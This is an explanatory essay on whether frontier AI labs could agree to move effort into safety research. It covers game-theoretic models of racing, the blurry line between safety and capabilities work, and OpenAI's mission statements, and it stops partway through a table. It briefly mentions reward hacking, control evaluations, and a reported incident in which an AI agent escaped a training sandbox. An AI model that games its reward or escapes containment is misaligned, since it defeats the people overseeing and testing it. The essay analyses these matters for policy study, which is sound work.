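# Agreements between AI developers to move effort into safety research, and the obstacle of missions to build AGI

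## What it would mean to move effort from capabilities to safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies have said they exist to build it, or to see that it turns out well. They also employ researchers who try to keep AI systems under human control, and they have written that failing to do so could be catastrophic. Since at least 2023, some of them have suggested that developers may at some point have to slow down together so that safety work can keep up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An agreement to move effort from capabilities to safety would affect each company's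 operations more directly, because it would change what its staff and computers work on.

### Frontier labs and their definitions of AGI

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify. Meta and xAI (the maker of the Grok models, now part of SpaceX) are close enough that most people would include them. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind, and whether they count depends on how large a gap the definition allows.

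California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A fixed computing threshold is easy to check, but as the frontier advances, companies well behind the leaders will eventually pass it too. An agreement that used the same test would therefore cover more and more developers.

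AGI has no generally accepted definition, as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, notes in a footnote. OpenAI alone has used two. Its 2018 Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but by 2023 the company was writing of systems "generally smarter than humans". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) refers to "transformative AI" and to systems that might equal or exceed human performance at most intellectual tasks. A system that could answer any scientific question but could not do a job unsupervised might meet OpenAI's later definition but not the one in its Charter. Two labs that promised to slow down "near AGI" could therefore have made different commitments.

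### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is meant to make models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Anthropic gives the examples of making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a model by rewarding good results.

Safety research is work meant to make models behave as intended, resist misuse and stay under human oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda, set out five problems, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists. They include reward hacking, where a system collects its reward through a loophole without doing the task, and scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. One proposed method for scalable oversight is debate, in which an AI system defends its answer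 against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer directly decides which system won. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out how it reaches its outputs. In March 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a search for categories of realistic user questions that reliably make a model act out of character.

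The two kinds of work also differ in what a researcher has to prove. Mainstream AI researchers only need to show that a system can do something. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have a harder job, because they must show what a system cannot be made to do, even by someone trying. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails on a benchmark are more informative than its score of 99.9%. This also makes it hard to say when safety research has had enough effort.

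In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus in the field on what counts as safety research, and proposed including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. That would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation, which many safety researchers treat as marginal. Their case for a broad definition is reasonable for an academic discipline, but the definition would be awkward in a contract. A lab that had promised to put more people on safety could keep its word by enlarging a privacy team, when its rivals had expected work on preventing loss of control of advanced systems.

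The line between safety and capabilities is even blurrier, and the best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and tuned the model on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

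The result, InstructGPT, behaved better. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It was also a much better product. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The gain in safety was limited because InstructGPT also followed bad instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

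Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses through such training. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported severe taxes in small models but "alignment bonuses" in larger ones, and found that the training improved programming in models that had already learned from code.

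Whether RLHF counts as safety research is disputed. Critics point out that it made AI systems more useful and more profitable, and so probably hastened the next generation. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research because the company's later safety methods built on it, better-behaved models can help with safety research, and proof that safety work is profitable may lead other developers to invest in it. Both sides can be right about the facts, so the same project can count as both safety and capabilities work, which makes it hard to classify in an agreement. OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, but also said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must rise. Measuring that ratio would require someone to decide which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

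Test scores are not much help in deciding whether work counts as safety or capabilities research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reduced 26 chat models' results on twelve ordinary capability tests to one general score per model, then checked whether popular safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's conversation matches human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" measures were hardly distinct from them. The models are old now, and both benchmarks measure what people like, which is less closely related to oversight than what some other safety tests measure. Even so, a lab that had promised higher scores on tests like these could achieve them by training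 a bigger model.

### What an agreement could move

An agreement could move people, computing power and calendar time.

The most natural way to measure effort is to count the staff who work on safety, as a number or as a share of the total. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether "a significant fraction" of a lab's employees should work on safety rather than capabilities. Of these, 49 agreed and none disagreed. But the question didn't specify a fraction, and the paper suggests that abstract wording may have raised agreement across the survey. Job titles are also a poor guide to who works on safety. Members of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, test the full extent of what the company's models can do, largely for safety purposes.

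Counting staff also leaves out research done by AI agents. Anthropic's researchers have built an automated agent that carries out safety fine-tuning, and labs can use similar agents for capabilities research. As agents do more of the research, the balance of effort between safety and capabilities will depend partly on how labs allocate computing power.

The computing power, or compute, used in a training run is often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while the final RLHF training of the same-sized InstructGPT took 60, or about 1.6% as much. They concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. A small share of compute can therefore do a lot,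 so the percentage a lab devotes to safety is, on its own, a poor measure of what its safety work has achieved.

Training runs are harder to classify as capabilities or safety work. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some methods, such as debate, work only on large models. If that is right, a lab could count the cost of its next large model as safety spending with some justification.

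Calendar time is how long developers have with models of a given ability before stronger ones replace them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why it matters, starting from a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely, capabilities research pushes the frontier outwards, and the danger is that the frontier moves beyond the safe range. If AI progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long with the systems at each level. For example, 100 safety researchers who would have had a year with a certain class of model would have only six months, and a lab would need 200 to put in the same hours. Even that might not make up for the lost time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Racing also tends to draw both human and AI labour towards capabilities, so the lab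 would be less inclined to pay for the extra safety researchers it needed.

The dates of a delay or pause in AI development are easy to record. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. It is hard to measure how much capabilities advanced between two dates, and the parties to an agreement would need a shared measure of capability to do it.

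### Four kinds of coordination

"Coordination" between labs can mean sharing information, adopting common safety standards, limiting the pace of progress, or pooling and reallocating research. These require very different things of a company.

Sharing information requires the least sacrifice from developers. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) urged frontier labs to share safety research and what they learn about new risks. Specialists mostly support sharing, but less so when it involves a company's plans. In the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 92% of those who answered wanted labs to exchange information on security threats and incidents. Only 42% wanted a lab to notify the others before deploying a powerful model, the lowest support for any of the survey's 50 practices.

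Common standards constrain labs a little more. OpenAI suggested that labs could agree on standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold against a model that tried to get around them. It compared the idea to building codes and fire standards. Meeting a standard takes staff and may delay a release. But a lab can meet it and still put all its remaining resources into capabilities, so any effect on how the lab divides its effort is a by-product.

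Limits on pace directly affect how long AI development takes. In 2023 OpenAI thought it might become important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed such limits in November 2026, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A week later Altman and Brockman took up the idea, with a plan that would require a lab to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. A limit on pace also does not determine how a lab uses the capacity it frees. Engineers who are not training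 a larger model could work on safety, or they could make the current model cheaper and sell more of it.

Pooled or reallocated research closes that gap, because the parties directly promise people and computers. They might fund a joint safety project, commit a fixed share of compute, or stop competing and help whoever is ahead. OpenAI's Charter has a clause of the last kind, and two of the survey's respondents independently proposed that all AGI labs adopt one. Only reallocation and limits on pace directly change how effort is divided between capabilities and safety. They also put a company at the greatest disadvantage if its rivals do not keep to them.

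### Agreeing to build AGI more slowly

Either would mean that a lab whose declared purpose is to build AGI builds it more slowly. OpenAI's leaders seem to feel the tension. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that people should stay in control and that AI should empower them, and called this belief both "the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

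There may be no contradiction here, since a developer can slow down and still build AGI later. In 2023, OpenAI said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, but it expected that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures". Anthropic's stated position went further. If safety turned out to be nearly unsolvable, it might be right to halt AI progress and put the collective effort into safety research. Anthropic added that the signs of such a situation could be sudden and hard to spot, so a lab that wants to keep building could easily decide that the time to halt has not come.

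## Why labs race, and when an agreement would hold

A lab that moves effort into safety gives up some speed, and how far it falls behind depends on whether its rivals slow down too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks why coordination should be so hard if both men want it.

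By that summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition saying that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gave the usual explanation in its headline. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to keep a promise to slow down unless someone punishes those who break it. But slightly different payoffs make a different game, in which such a promise can hold without punishment, and it isn't obvious which game the labs are playing.

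### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between shifting effort into safety and racing. The payoffs below are illustrative, and the first number in each pair is Lab A's.

| | Lab B shifts | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shifts** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B shifts, Lab A gets 4 by shifting too and 5 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by shifting and 2 by racing. Racing earns Lab A one point more whatever Lab B does, so racing "dominates" shifting. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both shifted.

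The game takes this form when the players care a lot about their relative position. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this for rival economies, each of whose payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. If safety work slows capability growth, each side cuts safety work to the lowest level it can.

However, the payoff of 5 leaves out the harm a lone racer would suffer if its carelessness caused a catastrophe. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff from 5 to 3, and that the other payoffs already account for it. Lab A now does better to shift if its rival shifts (4 rather than 3), but still does better to race if its rival races (2 rather than 1). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, in which both labs shift or both race. Both labs are better off if they both shift, and each will do so if it is confident that the other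 will.

People who disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma largely disagree about how dangerous racing is. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers set their own probability of doom with sliders, and that probability seems to be the right thing to debate.

Now suppose that a lab places an extra value *b* on being the one that builds AGI. Racing alone now pays 3 + *b*, while shifting together still pays 4, so the agreement holds by itself only if *b* is below 1. At *b* = 2, the lone racer gets 5 again and the game is the original prisoner's dilemma, even with the danger fully counted. A mission to build AGI adds to *b*, as do fame and any profit that comes only from being first.

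The size of the obstacle also depends on what the lab thinks it would give up by keeping the agreement. If both labs shift to safety research, one of them may still build AGI later. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, the agreement is worth 4 + *b*/2 to each lab, and it holds as long as *b* is below 2. A lab that wants AGI to turn out well and does not mind who builds it has a *b* of zero.

Repetition also helps an agreement hold. Suppose the labs play the original prisoner's dilemma many times, and each responds to a breach by racing in every later round. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 1 point at once and loses 2 in each round that follows. It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if, after every round, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. But a lab that expects AGI to end the race expects no later rounds in which it could be punished, so the threat is weakest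 when AGI seems close.

### How much the labs have to trust each other

In an assurance game, a lab has to judge how likely its rival is to keep its word. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation at the time. Let *p* be the probability that the other lab cooperates. Cooperating is rational if

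*p* × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if only I cooperate)

is greater than

*p* × (payoff if only I defect) + (1 − *p*) × (payoff if both defect).

With the assurance-game payoffs, this means 4*p* + (1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above one half, or above 1/(2 − *b*) with the bonus. A lab with *b* = 0.5 would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep the agreement, and one with *b* = 0.9 about 91% sure. So even a mission too weak to rule out an agreement can make it fragile. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing however sure it is of its rival.

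Askell and colleagues draw five conditions for cooperation from this inequality: high trust (*p*), a high value for mutual cooperation, a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a small gain for a lab that exploits a cooperative rival, and a bad outcome for everyone if all defect. These conditions suggest different terms for an agreement. For example, suppose the parties promised to help a lab that had slowed down alone, raising its payoff from 1 to 1.5. Without a bonus, the trust it needed would fall from one half to one third.

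Trust and incentives also affect each other. When a lab learns that its rival has more to gain from cooperating, it has more reason to trust that rival, and a lab that shows trust tends to be trusted in return. Distrust can build in the same way, and Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness because a single misread action could otherwise start the cycle.

They also qualify their starting assumption that being first is worth a lot. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better. Drug companies also gain from speed, but without an obvious race to the bottom on safety. The most likely reason, in their view, is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive for companies to sell unsafe drugs. If governments did the same for AI, labs would gain less from racing and would need less trust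 in one another.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real labs can cut safety a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a much-cited technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which each team chooses how much to cut.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity works much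 like the bonus *b*, since both measure how much better it is for a team to win than for a rival to win.

*µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions gains a team one point at most. When *µ* is large, one point rarely changes who wins, so teams have little reason to take the risk.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the risk of disaster also rises by *ε*/*n*, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose total safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time, or 20% if enmity is halved.

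The table gives the formulas for each level of knowledge, with two worked examples for a pair of teams. Safety never exceeds 1, and *Δ* is how far the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Risk of disaster | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 | 0% | 50% |
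| Only its own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ] | 42% | 67% |

Both examples are safest when teams know nothing about their abilities, because they then take the same moderate care whatever their ability, whereas a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When every team knows all the teams' abilities, close races are the most dangerous. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*. Its expected payoff is about *s* − *Δ* if it does so and (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. These are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the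 runner-up a reason to overtake it. If the two are almost level, *Δ* is close to zero and the leader takes almost no precautions.

The second example shows that when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference, it can be safer for teams to see one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The private-information formula also implies that goodwill between teams is not enough to make the race safe. With two teams and *µ* = 0.5, the risk of disaster stays close to two in three even as enmity falls towards zero. A team that took more care would probably lose to one that was less capable and less careful, so it cuts corners even though it hardly minds who wins. This resembles the bad outcome in the assurance game, where both labs race although neither has a bonus to gain.

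More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, a large field is unlikely to have a weak, reckless winner. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the risk by merging, sharing technology or agreeing to common aims.

The finding about information comes from a model in which the teams have made no agreement, so they use what they learn about each other only to decide how hard to race. Labs with an agreement would also use it to check that their rivals were complying. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the easiest form of coordination, in which labs tell each other what they have built. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

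### Voluntary commitments with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used evolutionary game theory to study agreements directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most, rather than calculate a best reply, and the researchers observe which strategies spread through a population of 100.

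In each round a developer works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is *v* times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If both developers are unsafe they finish sooner, so a low risk of disaster can be worth taking for the group. Safe development is better for the group once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, but unsafe behaviour still spreads unless the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, individual and collective interests conflict when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

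Punishing all unsafe behaviour also discourages risks the group would be better off taking. Han and colleagues therefore let developers offer each other a commitment to act safely, which takes effect only if both accept. A developer that refuses can race without penalty, while one that accepts and then cheats loses some speed. In the lower-risk part of the conflict zone, the strategy that spread was to commit, act safely with a partner that had also committed, race against anyone who had not, and punish cheats. At higher levels of risk, the strategy of always acting safely spread instead.

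The result depends on punishment that slows the cheat a lot and the punisher little. When punishment slowed both equally, some developers signed the commitment and raced anyway. Penalties from an outside institution worked about as well as penalties from the other party, and smaller penalties worked less well. So developers sign voluntarily, but penalties enforce the commitment afterwards. It is hard to see how one lab would slow another down in practice, though Han and colleagues suggest legal contracts and damage to reputation. A public pledge has no contract behind it, so only damage to reputation could enforce it.

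In this model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk, which fits a product failure better than a loss of control over AI that would harm everyone. If the danger were shared, labs would have a stronger common interest in safety, but a careful lab could not protect itself by being careful.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that took them 1.5 times as far, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general attitude to risk would matter. In later, exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done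 so, and when they were behind. The participants were not running companies, so this is weak evidence about labs, but it suggests that a rival's visible restraint may do more to encourage caution than another warning about the danger.

### Models from 2026

Economists have recently returned to the problem, and they disagree about whether labs could slow down without being forced to.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that an agreement between developers could sometimes hold. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective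 hazard", a measure of how much danger a permanent race starting at the safety threshold would bring.

If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), permanent pacing can't hold, because either firm would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms is not. Between these values, either can be an equilibrium. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. The situation there is like the assurance game, except that the firms can watch each other and respond, so they can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks away. A firm that slows down alone may not lose much. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed to the speed of safety progress until its rival caught up, and then raced again, earned about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Because of that loss,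 it would not slow down without some assurance about its rival.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, which is encouraging for an agreement that moves effort into safety research. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because if firms can build AI models internally long before anyone else sees them, a firm that cheats can gain a big lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, and as long as the hazard never gets too high, pacing survives only if the lag between building and deploying an AI model is short enough.

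In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while at moderate trust the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can make matters worse for a while, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second.

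Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In the paper's model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for capabilities research, then pass through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

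Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard before labs accepted it. The threshold is 0.25% under a common rule and 8.3% for a racing lab. Of the racing lab's 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to other labs, and 7.5 from the contest for a commercial prize, which is *b* in another form. When the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs took 55 months and the chance of catastrophe was 12%, even without a common rule.

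The prize accounts for most of the difference in risk partly because of assumptions in the model. The 75% chance of catastrophe in a race comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. The prize's share also depends on whether one removes the prize or the disregard for other labs first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

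In Gan's model, if every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute but could still choose how much to use for capabilities, the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would be 4.1%. Real labs would find it harder to shift this much compute to research, because they would have to take it from serving customers, who bring in no revenue in the model. Still, a promise to put more compute into safety may achieve much less than its parties expect if nothing limits capabilities research.

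The two sets of results differ mostly because they assume different things about what labs can observe and do. In Gan's model, labs set their research share once, so nobody can respond to a breach and a voluntary pledge unravels. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond at any time. Real labs can change course, but they often learn about a rival's progress late, so they probably fall between the two.

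The number of labs matters in most of these models. In Gan's main case, two racing labs put 11% of their compute into research, three put in 50%, and four put in the maximum of 95%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An agreement that leaves out a capable lab, or comes after several more labs have caught up, is therefore less likely to hold.

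### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also spread good safety practice, because a lab that shows a responsible practice is workable puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and stresses that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and many joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media. Other labs can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and public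 risk analyses can improve society's oversight.

In the two-lab game, this raises the payoff of a lab that shifts alone from 1 to 1 + *r*, where *r* is the gain in talent and reputation. If *r* is above 1, a lab does better by shifting even when its rival races, and if *b* is also below 1, both labs would shift without any agreement. But *r* doesn't make racing less attractive to a lab whose rival has shifted. If *b* is above 1, that lab still prefers to race, and the likely result is one careful lab and one racing lab. The advantage also fades as rivals copy the practice, because it no longer gives candidates a reason to prefer one lab.

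The mechanism seems most plausible for practices that outsiders can see and that barely slow a lab down, such as publishing a risk report. Putting a third of a lab's compute into safety would be expensive, and a talented engineer might well prefer the lab with the stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which is roughly what Amodei would predict. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well these measures work in the long run. Amodei has a stake in his claim about hiring, though he is in a good position to know what recruits tell him.

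Amodei concedes "a real tension", because a leading company can pull others along with more force, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the Carlsmith model used in *Against racing to AGI*, a leading lab that spreads good practice widens the safe range but also pushes out the frontier. We can't tell which has moved further from what recruits say about safety practices. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, though he admits many mistakes. He no longer seems to think it is enough, since he now wants legislation to govern the pace of development. He also still calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real".

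### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume identical players who agree about the danger. Suppose instead that Lab A thinks racing is dangerous enough to cut the payoff from racing alone to 3, while Lab B thinks the danger is exaggerated and still expects a payoff of 5. Lab B will race whatever Lab A does. Lab A, knowing this, will race too, although it would have kept an agreement with a lab that shared its fears. One sceptical lab can therefore prevent an agreement, and persuading it of the danger may matter more than the agreement's terms.

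Many models also treat safety effort or safety progress as fixed, although an agreement is meant to change both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rivals racing to AGI, lists among its limitations that safety research progresses at a set rate, whatever the players spend on it. Gan holds each lab's safety share fixed while the lab chooses its speed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold rises on its own. None of these models can show how much safety a lab would gain by moving 100 researchers into safety research.

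"Shifting" and "racing" are also harder to tell apart in a lab than on paper. A project like RLHF can count as either, so a lab could believe it was keeping the agreement while its rival saw a breach. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no clear breach to respond to. They also treat each lab as a single decision-maker, whereas a real chief executive has to deal with investors who want revenue and staff who can leave for a competitor.

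The labs' motives are the least developed part of the models. Askell and colleagues treat companies as purely profit-driven and regard this as close to a worst case, because other motives "will rarely push against" responsible development. A desire to be the one that builds AGI looks like an exception, since it is not about profit and it raises *b*. But a lab that cares about humanity should count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone, which would make its payoff from racing lower than that of a company that feared only for its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account. A mission "to build AGI that benefits everyone" could therefore make a lab more or less inclined to race, depending on whether its leaders put more weight on building AGI or on the benefit to everyone.

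## What the mission statements say

Outsiders can't observe *b*, the bonus a lab places on being the one to build AGI, but the lab's published purpose gives some indication. A lab whose purpose is to build AGI has failed if it steps aside, while a lab whose purpose is for AGI to turn out well can succeed even if someone else builds it.

Developers' mission statements fall into three groups. Some commit to building AGI or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), some commit to a good outcome whoever builds it, and some name neither. The wording comes from sources including tax forms, a stock-market prospectus and chief executives' letters, and companies change it fairly often.

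### OpenAI, 2015 to 2026

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, it wrote that its goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" (OpenAI, 2015). The announcement did not mention AGI, but the founders thought AI might one day match people at virtually every intellectual task. They wanted the world to have a leading research institution by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They did not say that OpenAI had to build such AI itself.

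OpenAI has changed the text of its 2015 announcement but kept the original date. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release, in which OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. On the current page, the sentence ends "as possible", without "safely", so it no longer makes safety a limit on how widely AI should be shared.

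OpenAI still uses the mission statement in its 2018 Charter, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI wrote that it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome", and it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The mission in the Charter is therefore an outcome, and building AGI is OpenAI's preferred way of reaching it. However, OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. So a lab may feel that it has to stay near the front even if it does not mind who builds AGI.

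OpenAI's tax filings are less well known. US non-profits describe their mission in these filings each year, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune magazine, compares OpenAI's descriptions. It lists six wordings, which amount to five changes rather than the six in the headline.

| Tax years | Wording | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
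| 2018–19 | Same phrase | Drops a promise to share plans and capabilities openly |
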